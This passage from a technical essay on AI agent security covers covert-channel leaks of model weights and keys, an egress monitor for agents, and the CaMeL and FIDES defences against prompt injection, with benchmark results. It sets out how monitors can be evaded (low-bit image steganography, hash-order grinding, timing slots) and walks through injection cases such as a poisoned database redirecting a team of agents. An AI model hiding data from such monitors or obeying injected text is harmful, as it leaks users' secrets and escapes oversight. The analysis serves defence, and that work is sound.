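The paper's most general theorem bounds both the amount of data leaked and the false-alarm rate, but the bound on false alarms drops below 100% only when the threshold is so loose that the bound on leaks rules nothing out. The evidence for the low false-alarm rate therefore comes from measurement, not from this theorem.

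The formula for a reply's capacity holds for any encoding, but the 0.5% figure depends on the number of near-ties, which varies with the prompt and the hardware. An accomplice could look for prompts that produce many near-ties, and the researchers say that nobody yet knows how much this would help. They also repeated one prompt 1,000 times with the same seed. About 5% of positions varied on OpenAI's hosted 4o-mini, compared with 0.2% for Llama 3.1 8B on their own system, so an attacker may be able to leak more data through a busy commercial service than through a laboratory machine.

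The seed needs protection as well. The paper's threat model lets the outside attacker choose seeds, but an appendix forbids it. The appendix's rule is safer, because if the attacker on the server could pick the seed, he could choose among many honest replies that would all pass the check.

### From a leak rate to a date

If a model takes up M gigabytes, the company sends out E gigabytes a day, and a fraction r of that can be hidden data, the theft takes

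T = M / (r × E) days.

In Rinberg and colleagues' example, the model is one terabyte and daily traffic is 1,000 gigabytes. Stealing the model takes one day if r = 1 and 1,000 / (0.005 × 1,000) = 200 days if r = 0.005.

The one-day figure is based on a thief who fills every reply with stolen data. Customers would notice this, and a simple filter for improbable text would catch it. A thief who had to write plausible sentences would need more than a day even without the new check, so the check would slow him down by a factor of less than 200.

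*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) points out that compression helps the thief. If he could shrink the weights tenfold and still have a useful model, a theft that would have taken 200 days would take 20. The paper also calculates the chance of catching a thief who faces the same risk of detection every day. If that risk were 1%, the company would have an 87% chance of catching him within 200 days but only an 18% chance within 20.

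The 200 days apply only to a thief who stays below the checker's threshold. A thief who ignores the threshold could still take the model in a day if nobody responded to the alarms. Detection can be quick. If 1% of replies carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 replies has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But the company then has to act, for example by withholding suspicious replies and generating them again.

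### When the secret is small

A limit of 0.5% of 1,000 gigabytes a day would still let 5 gigabytes of hidden data leave daily. This strongly limits the theft of a terabyte of weights but does not protect small secrets such as passwords and keys. If each token could carry 0.5% of 16 bits, or 0.08 bits, a single conversation could leak a 128-bit key in 1,600 tokens, which takes 16 seconds at 100 tokens a second.

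A 1993 guide from the National Computer Security Center makes the same point with two imaginary systems. The first processes 10,000 satellite images and has a hidden channel of 10,000 bits per second. A spy would need over three minutes to get each image and would get less than 0.2% of them in an hour, so the guide calls the threat negligible. The second system creates 64-bit encryption keys that last for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, a hundred thousand times slower than the first, would leak a key in under 11 minutes. The guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second for that system.

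| Secret | Size in bits | At 0.002 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 5 gigabytes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether someone is pregnant | 1 | 8 minutes | 1 second | Under a millisecond |
| Six-digit code | 20 | 3 hours | 20 seconds | Under a millisecond |
| Encryption key | 128 | 18 hours | 2 minutes | Under a millisecond |
| One-terabyte model | 8 trillion | 127 million years | 250,000 years | 200 days |

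Stealing a small secret can also give access to a large one. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a separate backup service and then needs only the key from the main system. Because the key is small, he could get the model even if the limit on replies held exactly as proved.

Moskowitz and Kang, in *Covert Channels*, argue that capacity alone is not enough to judge how dangerous a channel is, and propose a "small message criterion" as well. Capacity is a long-run average, so a channel that leaked a 128-bit key in its first second and carried nothing afterwards would have a long-run rate of zero.

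A developer therefore has to compare the total leak over the secret's lifetime with the secret's size, and leave a wide margin. If 88 bits of a 128-bit key leak, about a trillion possibilities remain, and a thief who can test guesses on his own computer can try them all. It helps to replace keys often, because bits of an old key are no use against a new one, but nobody can replace a diagnosis. Much of the information available to an email assistant is as short as the items in the first two rows of the table, and any limit that still lets the assistant send mail will let some of that information out.

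### A monitor for messages, images and sound

An assistant's messages have more channels for leaking data than a model's replies to plain prompts, because the assistant may also send pictures and audio. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, describes an output filter for all of these. Metere works for Enclawed, whose product includes the filter. Metere assumes that the attacker controls what the agent tries to send and when, and knows how the filter works, but cannot alter it. Metere concedes that one bit can always leak through whether a message is sent, and aims to make the remaining capacity small and measurable.

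The monitor treats different channels very differently.

| Where the data hides | What the monitor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, look-alike letters, order of data fields | Removes or standardises them | Closed in tests |
| Extra spaces, repeated punctuation, choice of synonyms, encoded strings | Flags them but lets them through by default | Detected, not limited |
| Average brightness of a picture | Rounds it to one of 8 levels | At most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per picture |
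| Order of a batch of pictures | Sorts them by a hash, a fingerprint computed from each file | Zero bits, according to Metere |
| Timing of messages | Can release them at fixed intervals, an optional setting | Zero bits in tests |

The brightness limit does bound that channel, because the monitor leaves only eight possibilities however the attacker chooses among them. The claim about the order of pictures is too strong, because an attacker who can alter the pictures slightly can try different versions until their hashes sort into the order he wants. Four pictures have 24 possible orders, so this takes about 24 tries on average.

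Fixed intervals don't eliminate the timing channel either, because the agent can leave a slot empty. Each slot then carries up to one bit, unless the monitor fills empty slots with dummy messages, which it does not do by default. With a slot every ten seconds, a 128-bit key could leak in about 21 minutes.

The monitor also keeps a budget of hidden bits for each destination. It estimates how many bits each message might conceal, subtracts them from the budget, and can delay or block suspicious messages when the budget runs out. This would limit how much hidden data could leave if the estimate covered every choice the agent made in writing the message. But the estimate comes from a scanner that looks for signs such as random-looking strings, and Metere accepts that the best hidden messages are undetectable. The scanner could therefore underestimate how many bits are hidden in ordinary-looking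 text.

With every protection switched on, Metere reports zero remaining capacity on all the tested text channels. The tests used encoders and matching decoders that Metere built, fifteen in all across text, pictures and sound. They measured mutual information, which is how much the decoder's output reveals about the bits that went in. Channel capacity depends on the best possible encoding, so a result from one encoder can establish only a minimum. The zero result therefore doesn't rule out that a different encoder could get data through.

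The picture filter rounds each colour value just enough to destroy data hidden in the lowest two bits. Metere acknowledges that an attacker could use the third-lowest bit instead and recover everything, and explains that removing that bit too would start to make the damage visible. With one hidden bit per pixel, a test picture of 128 by 128 pixels could carry 16,384 bits, enough for 128 encryption keys, while its average brightness stayed within the 3-bit limit.

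## CaMeL and FIDES: what a formal model adds and what it leaves out

Metere's monitor has to find hidden data in a message the agent has already written. Information-flow control avoids that search by labelling data and passing the labels on to anything computed from it. The software does not have to recognise a secret or an attack, so rewording either does not help an attacker. Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, both from 2025, apply this method to AI assistants.

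### Non-interference

The strictest goal for such a system is non-interference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined it for computers shared by several groups of people. One group does not interfere with another if nothing it does affects what the other can see. SRI, where researchers developed the theory, credits it with giving a formal basis to military systems that hold several levels of secrets. For data exfiltration, non-interference means that what an outsider sees must not depend on the secret.

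Suppose an assistant runs a program with two lines:

1. Send the diagnosis.
2. If the diagnosis is diabetes, send "hello".

Both lines violate non-interference, because a different diagnosis would lead to different messages. The first is an explicit flow, which copies the secret into the message. The second is an implicit flow, because the word "hello" contains nothing private but its arrival reveals the diagnosis. Labels on data catch the first line easily but can miss the second.

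A label usually records who may read a value and whether an outsider could have influenced it. When software combines two values, the result carries the restrictions of both. If Ana, Ben and Cal may read one document and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both. Anything computed partly from untrusted data is untrusted.

### One request through CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) reproduces their main example. In the example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker has altered the notes so that the assistant will mistake the attacker's address for Bob's.

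1. **Plan.** A planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document, send it.
2. **Read.** The program passes the notes to a second model, which cannot use tools. The notes fool this model, and it returns the attacker's address.
3. **Label.** An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It records that the address came from the notes and who may read the document. The planning model sees neither value.
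4. **Check.** Before the email goes out, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that receives the proposed action and the labels on its inputs. The attacker is not among the document's permitted readers, so the policy blocks the email or CaMeL asks the user.

Willison proposed the two models in 2023, without the labels. In his design the attacker could not add an action to the plan but could still redirect the email. Willison says he learned of this flaw from the CaMeL paper.

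The check does not establish that an address is Bob's. If the document's list of readers omits Bob, CaMeL will also stop the legitimate request. If the notes name the wrong document and Bob is allowed to read it, he will receive it. The policy controls where data goes, but the user can still get a bad result.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the simulated workplace used in the re-test of published defences. Later tests by other groups also found that CaMeL blocked the attacks, but it failed many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but this version completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, the rival defence introduced in the paper.

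In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an attacking model six rounds to improve each injection, with the number of times it had worked as the only feedback. On GPT-4o mini, this raised the attack's success rate against the filter PIGuard from 0% to 28%. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also caused the greatest loss of ordinary work on four of the five models. Ma and colleagues explain that rewording an injection does not help against a system that tracks where data came from, provided its policies are correct.

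Many of CaMeL's task failures happen because the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before anyone has seen it. The model also cannot plan for a request such as "do everything on my to-do list", because the actions are in the list, which it has not seen. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on filters succeeded most often on requests of this kind, so the tasks CaMeL cannot do include some of the hardest to protect.

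In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested the same models with and without CaMeL. They divided AgentDojo's tools among small teams of agents, with one agent assigning tasks to the others, and made 949 attacks on each model in each setting.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
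| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row provides no evidence about CaMeL, because no attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without it. On a second benchmark, of multi-step professional tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points, so better planners may reduce this loss.

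### A gap between agents

The middle column implies about nine successful attacks, and all of them exploited the same gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated it with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to email the data to an outsider.

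The coordinator and the database agent followed their plans, but the coordinator included the summary, with the injection, in its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the coordinator as its user, so its planning model took the injection as part of a trusted request and added the email to its plan.

CaMeL assumes that an agent's instructions come from someone trustworthy, which was true of the first agent but not the third. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that in any team with at least two agents and one untrusted source of data, if the agents can pass on what they read, some request will let untrusted data rewrite a plan.

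Their repair sends instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its labels as it moves between agents. This stopped the remaining attacks but lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on the second benchmark. The researchers ran all of these tests without CaMeL's policies, so the results cover only control of the plan. Even a policy on who may receive applicants' details might not have protected the original team, because the summary passed between agents as plain text and lost its labels.

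### How FIDES differs

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which plans one action at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also open the variable, but FIDES then treats its context as untrusted and blocks consequential actions such as payments.

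FIDES offers a compromise for some tasks. Suppose a user asks the assistant to check three emails and add any meeting they request to the calendar. The planning model needs only a yes or no on whether an email contains a request. FIDES can have a separate model read the email and restrict that model's output to yes or no. An attacker who controls the email then controls one bit of what the planning model receives. A developer can write a policy that accepts this risk but rejects free text from the same email.

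Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The task figures below are averages over its four environments.

| Planner | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks, and FIDES completed some of the work that the checks would otherwise have prevented. Its advantage over the ordinary planner with checks grew from 8 points to 16 with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model.

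The zeros depend on how the researchers set up the test. They labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, which gave FIDES labels that fitted the attacks perfectly. The developer of a real assistant has no such list of attacks. The researchers also reviewed the attacks that AgentDojo's own scorer had counted as successful and rejected some, including Slack messages that their policy allowed even when untrusted text had influenced the planner. The zeros therefore mean that no attack broke the policy, which is a weaker result than no attacker getting anything he wanted.

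One banking task shows how a label can be wrong. The user asks the assistant to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the subject line of an untrusted payment but showed the model the amount, which had a trusted label. The model judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. But whoever sends a payment chooses its amount, so an outsider might be able to trigger the change.

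### What exactly is guaranteed

CaMeL and FIDES assume much the same attacker. He can write any text in the sources labelled untrusted, and in FIDES's model he also sees the effects of some actions. He cannot alter the user's request, the planning model, the tools or the code that enforces the rules. If the labels and policies are correct, CaMeL guarantees that:

- the assistant takes only actions that appear in a plan written without untrusted data;
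- every action satisfies the policy for that action.

FIDES lets later actions depend on what the model has read, so it gives up the first guarantee in that form. It keeps the second and adds a property called explicit secrecy. Suppose two databases, d₁ and d₂, differ only in their private data, and let g be the series of changes the assistant made when it ran on d₁. Explicit secrecy requires g(d₁) and g(d₂) to look the same to the outsider.

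Because the definition holds g fixed, it does not cover what the outsider learns from the assistant's choice of g. It rules out the program line that sends the diagnosis, but allows the line that sends "hello" to diabetics. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker property deliberately. To enforce full non-interference, FIDES would have to block every publicly visible action after the assistant had used a tool that might read something private, such as one that opens the user's mailbox.

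Even so, FIDES can block some attacks that got past the rules on web addresses. In Ayush Paul's coffee-shop attack, Claude read the user's details from memory and then chose links one letter at a time. Under FIDES, an address that the model picks after reading private data gets a private label, even if the address itself is harmless. The policy would therefore have blocked the fetch if Anthropic had labelled Claude's memory as private and treated opening a page as sending data. It would not have checked page fetches that a developer had classed as read-only.

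The mathematics behind these guarantees is still incomplete. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that CaMeL's designers listed its lack of formality as a limitation. Costa and colleagues give a formal model, but it assumes that the language model always returns the same output for the same input, while commercial assistants usually pick their words partly at random. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a theory of information flow for a small programming language and expresses CaMeL's design in that language. In that theory, changing untrusted data cannot affect any value that passes a test for being trusted.

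### What lies outside the guarantee

A program can leak private information through a side channel. Suppose it fetches the same weather page once for every email from a clinic. The page's address contains nothing private, but the number of requests reveals the number of emails. FIDES's property does not cover the order of actions, and its model leaves out timing and the length of network packets.

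An attacker who cannot add a step may still influence which of the planned steps the assistant takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes a long program in advance, with branches for events such as a cookie notice appearing. An advertisement can imitate a cookie notice, and when the agent clicks to dismiss it, the click opens the attacker's site. A policy can't easily forbid this, because the same action might close a notice or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues expect any defence against such tricks on these agents to work only some of the time.

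**Wrong labels and policies.** Somebody has to decide who may read each document and which actions send data out. The FIDES paper infers an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, but notes that its owner may have shared it more widely. It also suggests that a system could mark a document as trusted after a prompt injection classifier has passed it, but warns that this could weaken the guarantee. If an attacker's text fooled the classifier, the system would mark it as trusted. A policy can also repeat a mistake from the earlier cases. For example, a rule that treated every Microsoft address as internal would have allowed the EchoLeak relay.

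CaMeL also applies its policies to one action at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before it runs, against rules such as "never isolate a computer until someone has confirmed the alert". If a path through the plan could break a rule, the planning model receives that path and tries again. This finds missing steps, but it can't detect a mistake in the rule itself.

CaMeL can ask the user to approve an action that its policy doesn't allow, and its designers acknowledge that people tire of such requests. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, paid testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw. A CaMeL user who approves every request gets no protection from the policy check, although the attacker still can't add steps to the plan.

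*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, an agent that runs on top of FIDES and is designed to ask for approval less often. Prudentia gives the planning model information about the labels and policies, so that the model can avoid plans that need approval. It asked up to 1.9 times less often than FIDES on AgentDojo, and completed up to 9% more tasks without asking at all.

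Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a text instead of approving each action. A to-do list of ten items then needs one approval instead of ten. But if an attacker has added an eleventh item, that approval covers it too, unless the user notices it in the text. Kolluri and colleagues measured how often the agent asked when nobody was attacking, and assumed the user would say yes. They did not test whether people could spot a hostile item.

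FIDES normally treats the assistant's reply to the user as harmless and applies no policy to it. That is unsafe if the chat window loads images, because the reply could then leak data through them, as was possible in Bing Chat and ChatGPT in 2023. Costa and colleagues say that a developer can apply the policies to replies as well. Even in a plain-text reply, an injected instruction could mislead the user by blanking out a summary or, presumably, putting a fraudster's phone number in it, and the user might act on it.

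### seL4 and Spectre

The security proof for seL4, which is much more thorough than any for an AI assistant, also left out an important channel. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. In 2013 Toby Murray and colleagues proved that it enforces a form of non-interference. Unlike most earlier proofs of this kind, theirs covered the actual code instead of a simplified description. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, reports 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof.

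A few years later, researchers discovered Spectre, a flaw in the design of most modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which way a program will branch and starts work on that path before the outcome is determined. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work has already changed which data is in its fast memory. Another program can detect the change by timing its own memory accesses and infer a secret that influenced the discarded work.

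Böhme writes that Spectre violated seL4's confidentiality guarantee. It did violate the guarantee a customer might think they had, that secrets do not leak. But the theorem remains valid for the channels in its model, and only for those. It covered data that one program stores and another reads, and excluded the fine timing of the hardware from the start. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumption that the hardware model includes every relevant channel, then states that this assumption is known to be false.

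The FIDES paper also states that timing is outside its model, and a reader who sees only the phrase "deterministic security guarantees" could make the same mistake as seL4's imagined customer. FIDES is weaker than seL4 in one respect, because its theorem concerns an abstract planning loop, while Murray's team proved theirs about the code that runs. An error in the Python that implements the loop could therefore leak data without contradicting the theorem.

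### What a broken guarantee reveals

Böhme argues that people must assume any sufficiently large system has exploitable flaws, whatever anyone has proved about it, and uses seL4 as one example. Most of his nine reasons apply to CaMeL and FIDES.

The first group concerns the property to prove. Developers may not know which properties matter until someone exploits a system that lacks one, and a precise version of a property can miss part of what they meant. Explicit secrecy, for example, is a precise version of "private data does not leak", but it doesn't cover the message to diabetics. The second group concerns reasoning with a model, because the model's assumptions may be false and it always leaves out some detail of the real machine. The third concerns people, who trust compilers and hardware they haven't checked and often care more about speed or cost than security.

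Böhme's evidence includes a study of two small processor designs, both with security proofs. Márton Bognar and colleagues identified nine assumptions behind the proofs and found a way to attack the designs through each one.

A defender of proofs can use the same study to argue the opposite. If a system leaks in a way its theorem rules out, at least one of the listed assumptions must be false, and an engineer can check them to find which. PIGuard's developers had no such list when an adaptive search broke it. They could train the filter on the texts that got through, but the result didn't identify a mistaken assumption they could correct.

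CaMeL's history supports this reply. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced all the remaining attacks to the assumption that an agent's instructions are trustworthy, and added a rule to the interpreter that enforces that assumption between agents. The rule does not depend on how the attacker words the injection. By contrast, a stronger search for attacks still got past DataFilter, which was trained to delete injections.

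But some failed filters have been just as informative. ZombieAgent showed that an attacker could supply the addresses ChatGPT was allowed to open, and EchoLeak showed that a trusted server would forward a request. Neither product had a proof, but each had a rule definite enough for an engineer to work out its assumptions. The advantage therefore comes mainly from definite assumptions, and a proof helps because it usually cannot be completed without them. Even then, an assumption can stay hidden in the model. For example, a theorem about an assistant with one user assumes that no other agent will pose as the user, but does not list this among its premises.

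Finding a false assumption is also much easier than removing it. Murray's team knew in 2013 that their proof left out timing. Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection* describes the group's work on extending the proofs. This requires a formal description of which parts of a processor the kernel can divide between programs or clear when it switches between them, and some of the work depends on a new processor instruction. In September 2026, Sison was still reporting progress in *Where are we with Time Protection?*

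Böhme recommends looking for a counterexample to each guarantee, repairing both the system and the method that missed the flaw, and starting again, rather than abandoning proofs. He believes this gradually closes the gap between the model and the real system, a gap that Herley and van Oorschot consider impossible to close. The process has no natural end, because finding one gap doesn't show how many others remain.

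CaMeL and FIDES offer more assurance than a filter that has passed its tests, even though no proof about them could be final. If the policy is correct and the enforcement is sound, the attacker's wording no longer matters. An auditor can then concentrate on who may read each document, which actions outsiders can see, and what the interpreter does when the user clicks "yes".
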